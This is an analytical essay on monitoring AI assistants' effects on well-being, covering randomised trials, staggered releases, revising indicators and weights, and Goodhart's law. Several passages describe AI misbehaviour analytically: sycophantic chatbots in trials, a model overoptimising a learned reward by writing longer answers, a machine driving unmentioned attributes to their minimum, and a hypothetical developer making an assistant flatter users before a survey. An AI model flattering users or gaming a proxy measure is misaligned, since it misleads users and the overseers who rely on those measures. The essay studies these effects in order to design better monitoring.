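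People who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent most of it on them. Someone who loses access to one chat assistant can switch to a competitor just as easily. A trial that blocks one product therefore shows whether it is better or worse for people than the product they would use instead. If all assistants made their users equally lonelier, only a trial that blocked them all, as Zhao and colleagues' trial did, would detect the effect.

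### Varying how the chatbot behaves

Researchers can also give everyone a chatbot and vary what it does. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant had a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain the fall, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons between the assigned groups are more reliable. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, after adjustment for time spent chatting.

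Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested flattery, which could also be an easy way to raise survey scores. In their three-week study, 1,364 Americans either had no chatbot or discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people, so an indicator that counted only meetings with friends would have missed this difference.

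Each group had about 340 people, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.21 by the simple formula. When a study can only just detect an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, so the true difference may be smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose dilemmas in which flattery could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship. The result shows what flattery can do in those conversations, but ordinary use includes many other kinds.

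Other trials suggest that effects on general well-being over a few weeks are close to zero. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity in five steps, from colder to more eager for a relationship. After four weeks of weekday conversations, 2,028 British adults showed no difference in emotional health between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions (−0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The narrow interval makes a large average effect unlikely.

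In the same trial, participants with a relationship-seeking model were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given such a model, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. An average can hide such cases, so a monitor should report how many people got much worse as well as the average change.

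In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the comparison group, about hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice. Two to three weeks later, the two groups did not differ in well-being, and about the same share of each, 6% to 8%, had symptoms of depression or anxiety that had clearly worsened. Because everyone talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether doing so was better than not talking to one.

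*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with people who played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, but the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks.

These trials suggest that effects on relationships and attachment are easier to find than effects on mood. They are little help with the hypothetical teenagers, since the larger trials studied adults and none of them tested reading, writing or reasoning. Skills may also take years to decline, and these trials lasted only weeks.

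Experiments can also lag behind model releases. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs between January and April 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A monitor could save time by keeping a panel of volunteers whose baselines it had already measured and giving each new model to a random subset of them when it came out.

### Staggered releases, usage records and hold-out groups

Some effects take longer to appear than a paid trial lasts. Researchers can instead use a *staggered release*, in which a product reaches some regions, schools or employers before others, and compare the change in the early places with the change in the late ones. Allcott and colleagues report that Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used Facebook's spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005 to show that the site worsened students' mental health.

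The method assumes that places that get the system early and places that get it late would have changed in the same way without it. This is easier to believe if the developer fixes the schedule in advance and draws the order at random. The comparison is much weaker if the developer launches first in its most promising markets.

In the invented case, the company releases the assistant a year later in some regions, so the monitor can survey similar adults and teenagers there. It also surveys customer-service staff at firms that have not bought the assistant, to compare with the workers at firms that have. During the year, a new law shortens office hours but exempts shift workers. Adult users gain 30 minutes of free time a day, and adults without the assistant gain 27. Job quality falls from 60 to 42 at firms with the assistant and from 60 to 52 at firms without it. The table uses each group's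 own weights, as before.

| Group | Change with the assistant | Change without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult users | +0.063 | +0.060 | +0.003 |
| Teenage users | −0.036 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Customer-service workers | −0.127 | −0.050 | −0.077 |
| Pooled by size | +0.038 | +0.042 | −0.004 |

Nearly all of the adult users' gain came from the law. The assistant accounts for 10 of the 18 points that the workers lost in job quality, and without it their score would probably have stayed just above the floor of 50. The result pooled by group size also changes sign.

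Releasing an AI system by workplace or school requires larger samples. Ruan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that introduces AI to about 2,000 roles over twelve months, using the later business units as a comparison. People in the same unit share a manager and a workload, so their answers resemble each other. This increases the required sample by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a unit and *ρ* is the correlation between its members. With units of 100 people and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 5.95. If half the staff start early, the smallest effect the firm could reliably detect is about 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.125 for 2,000 unrelated people. The comparison also ends once every unit has the system.

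A panel with usage records surveys the same people repeatedly and links their answers to their logs. This requires the developer's data and the users' permission. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT's companion report on the trial by Fang and colleagues, describes such an arrangement, in which participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data.

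A monitor can use logs to identify a product's heavy users but not to establish whether heavy use causes harm. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes, and becoming lonelier may have led some of them to chat more. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, giving up AI reduced loneliness about equally for heavy and light daily users, but more for people who had held their accounts longer. Allcott and colleagues compared standard non-experimental methods with their own experiment and found errors in unpredictable directions, so a monitor can't apply a fixed correction.

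**Hold-out groups.** A developer can also withhold a feature, such as memory of earlier conversations, from a random share of its users for a long time. Kirk and colleagues ran a short version of this test by giving only some participants a model with such memory, and found no effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. A hold-out group could extend the test to years.

In the invented case, 1% of adult users is 8,000 people, more than the 6,280 needed to detect an effect of 0.05. For teenagers, 1% is 1,500, slightly too few even for an effect of 0.1. These numbers assume everyone answers the survey. The monitor would also need proof that the developer had withheld the feature, and withholding a feature that protects users from serious harm would be unethical.

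### Effects outside the comparison

All these designs have trouble with effects that spread from users to other people.

| Design | What the developer has to provide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users to stop | Nothing for small trials; invitations, account blocks and data for large ones | Effects on friends and colleagues; what would happen if everyone stopped |
| Varying behaviour | Different versions of the product, or a model that researchers can modify | Effects on non-users and employers; the effect of using AI at all, unless one group has none |
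| Staggered release | A fixed schedule by region, school or employer | Effects that spread to late adopters through trade or competition |
| Panels with usage records | Individual logs, with users' consent | Non-users, unless the panel recruits them; hidden causes of both use and well-being |
| Hold-out groups | Long-term random exclusion, with proof | Effects on non-users and markets; effects of the rest of the product |

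Suppose using the assistant leads a teenager to see her friends less. Those friends then see less of her, even if they don't use it. If the trial's comparison group includes those friends, the trial will underestimate the effect, because their social connections have fallen too. Randomising whole schools avoids much of this error but requires a larger sample. Allcott and colleagues similarly note that one person quitting social media may have a different effect from many people quitting at once.

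Markets cause the same difficulty in measuring the effect on workers. The invented firms without the assistant may have pushed their staff harder because competitors had cut their prices. If that explains the whole drop from 60 to 52, the assistant is responsible for all 18 points lost at the other firms, not 10. The monitor could survey similar workers in places where none of the competing firms use AI, if it can find any. Otherwise it should report a range of 10 to 18 points and explain the assumption behind each end.

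### Testing Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues propose to judge AI systems by their Return on Flourishing, the gain in well-being per unit of resources invested. They describe it as *counterfactual*, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened without the system. But they write the formula as

RoF = (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ) / *C*ₜ,

where *F* is an index of flourishing, *t* is the starting time and *C* is the resources invested. The top line is a before-and-after difference, with no term for people who don't have the system.

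In the paper's own model, the change in flourishing depends on the AI system, institutions and the environment, but the formula includes the effects of all three in the AI system's return. If the invented assistant costs 40 dollars per person, its return is 0.038/40 = +0.00095 when the groups are pooled by size. Subtracting the change in the comparison groups removes the effect of a law on office hours and gives a return of −0.004/40 = −0.0001, which means the product is slightly harmful despite its apparent success.

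The formula can also make a helpful system look harmful. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app for American college students, designed to distinguish between raising well-being and protecting it from a decline. Suppose, in another invented example, that students' average well-being falls from 0.60 to 0.55 during a term with an app, and would have fallen to 0.50 without it. The app has prevented half of the decline, but the formula gives it a negative return.

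Dividing by cost can enlarge the error of crediting a product with changes it didn't cause. Suppose two products have no effect, and everyone's index rises by 0.04 that year for other reasons. If one product costs 40 dollars per person and the other costs 4, their measured returns are 0.001 and 0.01 per dollar, so the cheaper one looks ten times as good.

The repair is simple to write down:

RoF = (change with the system − change in the comparison group) / *C*ₜ.

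Much of what Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere supports this version. Their hypothetical firm uses late-adopting units as a comparison, and they call for randomised trials in which some people abstain from AI. But they also recommend business pilots that measure flourishing before and after adoption, and without a comparison group those pilots would repeat the mistake. Even the corrected return needs a margin of error. Another sample could easily turn an estimate of −0.004 positive, but the workers' loss of 0.077 would be much harder to explain by chance in a reasonably large survey.

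## Revising indicators and weights as trade-offs change

The invented monitor measures free time, skills, social connections and job quality. Teenagers could become emotionally dependent on the assistant, and anxious whenever they can't reach it, without those indicators changing much. A periodic revision can add the missing indicator, but somebody has to notice the harm by other means first. By then it is usually too late to measure how things stood before the harm began.

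A general question about life satisfaction might give an earlier warning. If satisfaction falls among users but not in the comparison group, while the listed indicators hold steady, the list probably leaves something out. This is a weak signal, because chatbot trials so far have found effects on attachment more easily than effects on general well-being.

### How slowly the Better Life Index changes

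The OECD's index grew from 20 indicators in its first edition, in 2011, to 24 in the 2017 edition, while keeping the same eleven dimensions. Balestra and colleagues record that the OECD added job security, personal earnings, housing costs, years in education and water quality. It dropped the employment rate of mothers with school-age children after the site began to show results by gender, and it replaced the assault rate with the share of people who feel safe walking alone at night.

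The next overhaul took much longer. The index draws on the OECD's full dashboard, which *The future of the OECD Well-being Dashboard* (Exton and Fleischer, 2019) proposed expanding from 57 indicators to 77, with loneliness among the additions. *OECD ‘더 나은 삶 지수(BLI)’의 동향과 함의* (정, 2026), a Korean analysis of the redesigned index, reports that the OECD announced it in 2020 and released it in November 2025. The index again has 24 indicators, but 13 of them now measure inequality or deprivation. The OECD added loneliness to the full dashboard in 2024, five years after the proposal, but the index still doesn't include it.

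The OECD has decent reasons for this pace. It needs comparable data from 38 countries, and it added loneliness as an indicator once such data existed. Exton and Fleischer also advised against major changes because they would have made the framework less consistent with national ones and less familiar to its users.

Every revision also breaks the time series. The OECD warns that different versions of the index are not comparable, because both the indicators and the assumptions behind the calculation change. Sometimes only a definition changes, as in 2024, when the OECD lowered its limit for harmful fine-particle pollution from 10 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre, following new health guidance. Lowering the limit can only increase the share of people above it, even though the air is no dirtier.

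Changing the list of indicators can greatly change a country's rank. 정 calculated that South Korea ranked 32nd of 38 on the old list with 2022 data and 19th on the new list with data up to the end of 2024, mainly because the indicators had changed. On one new indicator, exposure to extreme heat, Korea scored 10 out of 10 because nobody there lived through two weeks of days above 35°C. It scored 0.18 on air pollution, and the average of the two put it eighth for environmental quality. The Korean government had made a better rank in the index an official goal in 2018, so a rise caused by the new list could easily have been mistaken for progress.

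AI developers can update their models much faster than the OECD updated its dashboard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August 2025 with the one that replaced it on 3 October, seven weeks later. One interval doesn't establish a rate, but a developer that replaced its model every seven weeks would go through about 37 versions in the five years the OECD took to add loneliness to its dashboard.

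OpenAI was slow to turn a known risk into a routine test. According to Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024), the company warned in August 2024 that users might become emotionally dependent on its model. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. A single company doesn't need 38 countries to agree, so the need for international agreement on statistics can't explain all delays of this kind.

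### A revision procedure

A monitor could revise its list in four steps.

1. **Collect open reports.** Parents, teachers, unions, doctors and users can report any harm they think the list misses. The OECD (2024) already invites people to share their experiences on its Digital Well-being Hub. It also notes that 40% of adults in its member countries lack basic digital skills, so a web form needs a phone line next to it, and visits to schools and workplaces. The number of reports probably depends on press coverage as much as on harm. Staff should use reports to decide what to test, and never to estimate how common a harm is.
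2. **Run a trial indicator.** The next survey puts the new question to a random part of each stakeholder group and its comparison group. The result has no weight in the index yet. Before the trial, staff write down what result would lead to adoption, and by what date they will decide.
3. **Run both lists for a year.** In this overlap year, staff calculate the old and new readings from the same people's answers, and ask those people to rate all the dimensions again, including the new one.
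4. **Adopt the new list.** Staff publish the new reading as the main one, connect it to the old series, and look for an indicator to drop.

Lists of indicators mostly grow unless people make a deliberate effort to drop some. What Works Wellbeing's *OECD and wellbeing frameworks* reports that when Britain's statistical office reviewed its measures of national well-being, the number of indicators went from 44 to 60. In the invented monitor, adding a fifth dimension would raise the chance of at least one false alarm per round from 46% to 54%.

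If the first reports of emotional dependence arrive in the year after the release, the trial takes place in the second year, the overlap in the third, and the new list takes over in the fourth. Waiting until then to warn people would be far too slow to protect anyone. Only the index has to wait, because it must be comparable with earlier figures, so the monitor can publish the trial result as a warning in the second year.

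Behaviour tests are quicker to revise. Developers can run a new test on an old model for as long as they keep the model, but nobody can go back to last spring to survey teenagers about how they feel. OpenAI ran its new test of emotional reliance on both the August and the October model. It reports that the share of acceptable responses in more than 1,000 difficult conversations rose from 50% with the August model to 97% with the October model. OpenAI also cautions that its methods will evolve and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

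### Why the reading drops from 0.62 to 0.55

By the third year of the invented case, the company has changed the assistant so that it gives teenagers hints instead of finished homework. Their skills score has recovered from 44 to 52, and the share who often see friends or family has risen from 74% to 78.5%. Free time is still 5.5 hours and the school score is still 60. With the teenagers' original weights, the old list of indicators gives 0.62, above the 0.593 from before the release.

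Answers to the new survey question show that 14.6% of teenage users have signs of emotional dependence on the assistant. The designers have set the scale so that a rate of 20% scores 0 and a rate of 0% scores 1, which gives this result a score of 0.27. Teenagers rate the new dimension 5 out of 10 and leave their other ratings as they were. Their ratings now sum to 25 instead of 20, so each of the old weights shrinks by a fifth.

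| Dimension | Score in the overlap year | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Skills | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Social connections | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Job quality (school) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Freedom from emotional dependence | 0.27 | none | 0.20 |
| **Index** | | **0.62** | **0.55** |

Both readings describe the same teenagers in the same year, so the difference of 0.07 can't be a change in their lives. It comes from the change of definition. When the old weights all shrink in proportion, the difference is

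weight of the new dimension × (its score − the old index) = 0.20 × (0.27 − 0.62) = −0.07.

Adding a dimension that scores below the old index lowers the reading, even if that dimension is improving. Suppose the index on the old list rose from 0.59 in the second year to 0.62 in the third, when the new list gave 0.55. If the monitor switched lists in the third year without an overlap, the public would see a drop from 0.59 to 0.55.

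The usual repair is to link the two series. The monitor subtracts 0.07 from every earlier reading, so that the old and new series meet in the overlap year. The reading before the release becomes 0.523 and the first-year reading 0.487, so the drop between them is still 0.036. Multiplying the earlier readings by 0.55/0.62 would also link the series, but it would shrink the first-year drop to 0.032. Subtraction suits this index better because the monitor reports changes in points, not percentages.

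Linking has a serious weakness for AI because it assumes that the gap between the lists was always 0.07. Before the release, teenagers couldn't depend on the assistant, so the new dimension would have scored 1, and the new list would have given 0.8 × 0.593 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.675.

| Series | Before the release | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list | 0.593 | 0.620 | +0.027 |
| Linked series | 0.523 | 0.550 | +0.027 |
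| New list, recalculated for the past | 0.675 | 0.550 | −0.125 |

The linked series shows a small gain, but the recalculated series shows a large loss. A monitor that only linked its series would have added emotional dependence to the list of indicators and then removed its effect from the trend. It should recalculate past values wherever possible and use linking only for the remaining periods.

Recalculation is easy here because the starting level is zero by definition. If the indicator also covered dependence on other chatbots, some teenagers might have been dependent already, and the loss would be smaller. For a harm such as poor sleep, the monitor would have to estimate the starting level from similar teenagers without the assistant. It needs that comparison anyway, because the changes in the table don't account for other causes.

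### What happens to things left off the list

In the invented case, the company fixed the problems its monitor measured while a harm it didn't measure grew. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete goal always leads to a bad outcome.

1. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
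2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another.
3. The person gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of the attributes.
4. The machine pursues that goal as far as it can. As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a mentioned one. If the process settles anywhere, it settles with every unmentioned attribute at its minimum.
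5. The early trades may be worth making. But if each further gain is worth less, or costs more, than the one before, the trades eventually do more harm than good. If at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, the person ends up worse off than any level one cares to name.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four can't sum to more than 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The stages below are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

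| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community well-being | Stated goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The stated goal improves at every stage, but the total rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Someone who watched only revenue and engagement would miss that decline.

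Updating the goal in time can prevent the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value a little more of it would add, divided by the resources it would use. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2 × the attribute's current level). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and community well-being, so the designers were right to list revenue and engagement. Midway, all four are equal. By the later stage, the system's success in raising revenue and engagement has reversed the order, and the goal should list diversity and community well-being instead.

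The person is guaranteed to keep gaining if the goal always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the world doesn't change too much between updates. The amount of change depends on the system's speed multiplied by the time between updates, so a system that changes people's lives five times as fast needs revisions five times as often. The guarantee also requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as the goal requires. If the system can destroy a great deal of value for a tiny gain, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider having the system leave all omitted attributes unchanged, but they admit that this is hard when the list of such attributes is long and unknown.

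Several of the model's assumptions fail for an AI monitor. The most important one to fail is that the person can observe everything she cares about, including what the goal leaves out, and knows how much each attribute currently matters. A monitor revises its list because it lacks that knowledge. The result is therefore a good argument for revising often, but it does not assure that a revision will find a harm nobody has noticed. Open reports and trial indicators are needed to find such harms.

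The person in the model can also replace the machine's goal at will, whereas a monitor can only publish its findings and hope that the developer or a regulator acts. The model has only one person with one set of values, but the three invented groups would disagree about which attributes belong at the top of the list.

Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Companies also want revenue and a good reputation, so they don't pursue a dashboard score without limit. Resources aren't fixed either, since a better-designed assistant could both save teenagers time and improve their writing. The NeurIPS review summary for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was mostly positive but included a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. The results probably apply best where one easily measured quantity, such as time spent in an app, dominates a company's decisions.

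### When people's weights change

The model also assumes that people's values stay the same, but values change, and an AI system could be part of the reason. Teenagers who have had a homework assistant for two years might care more about free time because they have got used to it, or less about writing because they no longer do much of it.

Better Life Index users usually gave more weight to the dimensions they were more satisfied with, but the link was weak. Balestra and colleagues converted each person's satisfaction ratings and weights into shares of that person's totals. In the nine dimensions with a clear link, each extra percentage point of satisfaction went with an extra 0.05 to 0.14 percentage points of weight. Income satisfaction had no link to income's weight in about 88% of the sample and a clear link in the remaining 12%.

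The survey asked everyone only once, so we can't tell from this whether people come to value what they have. People who care about their community may instead join clubs, make friends and end up satisfied with their social lives. An outgoing temperament could also produce both answers. Balestra and colleagues say their data can't separate cause from correlation.

In the comparison of countries, users in countries with lower incomes, weaker community ties or worse work-life balance gave those dimensions more weight, as if people valued what they lacked. Civic engagement was the only dimension for which a better national result went with a higher weight.

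To find out whether an assistant changes people's weights, the monitor has to treat the weights as an outcome. It can ask people for their ratings before they get the assistant and again a year later, and compare any change with that in a randomly chosen comparison group.

In a variant of the invented case, teenagers change their ratings after the first year. Free time rises from 4 to 8 and school from 2 to 3, while skills fall from 6 to 4 and social connections from 8 to 5. Their lives have changed exactly as in the original case.

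| Weights | Before the release | After one year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights in both years | 0.593 | 0.557 | −0.036 |
| New weights in both years | 0.612 | 0.630 | +0.018 |
| Original weights before, new weights after | 0.593 | 0.630 | +0.036 |

The last row is what a monitor would publish if it simply used each year's latest survey. It mixes two different things, which a short formula separates:

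change in the index = original weights × change in scores + change in weights × new scores,

added up over the four dimensions. Here the first part is −0.036 and the second is +0.072. All of the apparent improvement comes from what teenagers say they want, and none from what has happened to them. A monitor should never publish that mixture as a change in well-being.

**Fixed weights**, set before the release, prevent a developer from improving its result by teaching users to care less about what they are losing. But they become outdated. A 13-year-old who answered before the release is 16 by the third year, and the new 13-year-olds have never had a say. People may also learn from experience. Someone who had never had a free evening may discover that it matters more than she expected, and it would be patronising to treat her new opinion as damage.

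**Updated weights** reflect what people want now. The monitor needs at least one new survey after the third-year revision anyway, because the original ratings don't cover emotional dependence. Applying the new weights to both years at least makes the comparison consistent. But a harmful product can lower people's expectations and then score well for meeting them.

One compromise is to take the updated weights from similar people who don't have the assistant. This removes changes caused by the assistant but keeps those that come from age, fashion or the economy. But those people have never lived with the assistant, so they may misjudge its benefits and drawbacks.

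**Dual weights** seem the best choice. The monitor publishes two results, one with the original weights and one with the latest, each applied to both years. If the two agree, the change in values doesn't affect the verdict. If they have opposite signs, as they do here, the monitor should say so and use the comparison group to find out whether the assistant shifted the weights. Until it knows, the result with the original weights is the safer basis for a warning, because the assistant can't have influenced ratings people gave before it existed.

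## How developers could raise the scores without improving lives

A company can raise its dashboard scores by making its assistant better for people or by targeting the scores directly. The second approach doesn't always involve cheating. The company may sincerely believe that its product is improving, because it looks at the same numbers as everyone else.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical patterns tend to collapse once people use them for control. The version people usually quote is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

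| Variant | What goes wrong | An example from a well-being monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck, so picking high scores also picks lucky errors | The best of ten assistants does worse in the next survey |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal in the usual range but not at the extremes | Half an hour more free time is welcome, but eight hours more may mean a lost job |
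| Causal | Someone changes the measure by a path that bypasses the goal | The assistant arranges five-minute meetings so that teenagers "see friends" on three days a week |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A developer makes the assistant flatter users before a survey |

Only adversarial effects require someone with different aims. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of a causal effect in AI training. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a learned quality score rates longer answers higher, and a model trained on that score writes longer answers that are no better.

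The standard story about adversarial effects comes from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

How much harm follows depends largely on the errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. They start from

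*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. To represent optimisation, they keep only the cases in which *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raise *m*.

In the benign form of this problem, the goal *G* and the error follow unrelated bell curves. If the goal's variance is four times the error's, the cases that score above a threshold *m* have an average *G* of about 0.8*m*. Stricter selection therefore still finds better cases, but the correlation between the measure *M* and *G* among those cases shrinks towards zero, so *M* gradually becomes useless for ranking the best ones.

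In the paper's example of the strong form, very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal *G* is lowest. The average *G* is then about (*η*/*m*)^(*k* − 1), where *m* is the threshold, *η* is the smallest possible error, and *k* describes how quickly large errors become rare. With *k* = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average *G* to a quarter of its value.

A monitor's index can't go above 1, so these limits don't apply to it literally, but the strong form still describes a real danger. If the companies whose products help people least also work hardest to raise their scores, the highest-ranked products may be the least helpful.

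### What rewards do to unmeasured work

Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used the example of a home-remodelling contractor to prove that such critics can be right even when the test is perfectly reliable.

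1. The contractor divides his attention between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which she can't. Without any care, the job is worthless to her.
2. On a fixed wage, he is happy to work up to a certain point and doesn't mind how he divides that work. He therefore divides it as she asks.
3. If she adds a bonus for speed, every hour he spends on care costs him money. He puts all his attention into speed, and the job is worthless.
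4. A penalty for speed also does worse than a fixed wage, because he then neglects speed altogether.

Suppose the value of a job is the hours a worker spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. On a fixed wage, 20 hours of each give 400. With a bonus for speed, he might work 50 hours instead of 40 but produce nothing of value, because he spends none of them on care. The best simple contract therefore has no bonus.

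This result is so stark because each hour of attention to one task leaves an hour less for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rewarding the measured task is more worthwhile when doing it makes the unmeasured task easier. For instance, an AI developer that reduces wrong answers may save users time and also help them learn.

Instead of a fixed wage, AI developers earn money from subscriptions and advertising, which already reward them for growth and often for time spent in the app. A well-being score that affects sales could offset some of that pressure. That is a reason to have one, even though the contractor's case, taken literally, suggests that nobody should reward a good reading from the monitor. But the score would also draw engineers away from working on any harm that isn't on the list, such as emotional dependence in the first two years of the invented case.

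### The cheapest way to raise the index

A company can use the published weights to work out which improvements would raise its overall score most. In the invented case, the weights pooled by group size are 0.355 for free time, 0.255 for skills, 0.23 for social connections and 0.16 for job quality. Suppose a month of an engineering team's time can raise either the free-time score by 0.02 (four minutes a day) or the social-connections score by 0.005 (about 0.3 percentage points).

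| Where the effort goes | Weight | Gain in the dimension | Gain in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 0.355 | 0.02 | 0.0071 |
| Social connections | 0.23 | 0.005 | 0.0012 |

Effort spent on free time raises the score about six times as much as the same effort spent on social connections, mostly because free time is easier to raise and partly because it has a higher weight. A company that assumed equal weights would still expect four times the gain from free time. Even under the teenagers' own weights, which count social connections twice as much as free time, the gain from free time would be twice as large.

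Four more minutes of free time are a real benefit, so choosing the easier task isn't gaming in itself. The problem arises when the company increases free time by making something else worse. If the assistant saves people 20 minutes a day by finishing their homework and office reports, the extra free time adds 0.0355 to the index, which is enough to offset an 11-point drop in everyone's skills score.

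*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how a major English hospital harmed patients by meeting a target. From 2001, the Department of Health published a star rating for each public health-care organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. One target limited how long new eye patients waited for an appointment. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

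Facebook's measure of "meaningful social interactions" shows that people can find the easiest way to raise a score without seeing its weights. In 2018 the company changed its news feed to favour posts that got friends and family talking, and said this would be better for people's well-being. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the internal scoring in a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, so ten long, angry comments were worth as much as 300 likes.

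Facebook had picked a measure that was plausibly linked to friendship, but publishers and political parties soon found that anger was the easiest way to raise it. According to an internal report from 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new measure. Something similar could happen to an AI monitor if companies that build products on an assistant learn which behaviour its developer rewards.

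### Choosing who and what gets measured

A company can also improve a reading by influencing who answers. Suppose a third of the teenagers in the invented case use the assistant heavily and their index has fallen by 0.120, while the index of the other two-thirds has risen by 0.006. The average is the published change of −0.036. If the company supplies the contact list and leaves out most heavy users, perhaps because they use a parent's account, the measured change moves close to +0.006.

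Employers could also bring a group's average up to the floor by helping only its better-off members. The customer-service workers' average job quality is 42, and the floor is 50. If half the workers are at 60 and half at 24, their employers could reach the floor by raising the better-off half to 76 and doing nothing for the rest. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some services met this target by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would leave rural patients waiting longer.

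The ambulance services also had leeway in defining which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share they classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. In a third of the services, investigators found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to get them under eight minutes. If an AI monitor relied on a developer's own logs, the developer could alter them in the same way.

Companies can also choose which products to put forward. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions there in one month before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test many versions and publish only the best score, and nothing guaranteed that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

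To measure how much this could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. By its own estimate, picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that the study's simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width. The study reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions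 in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

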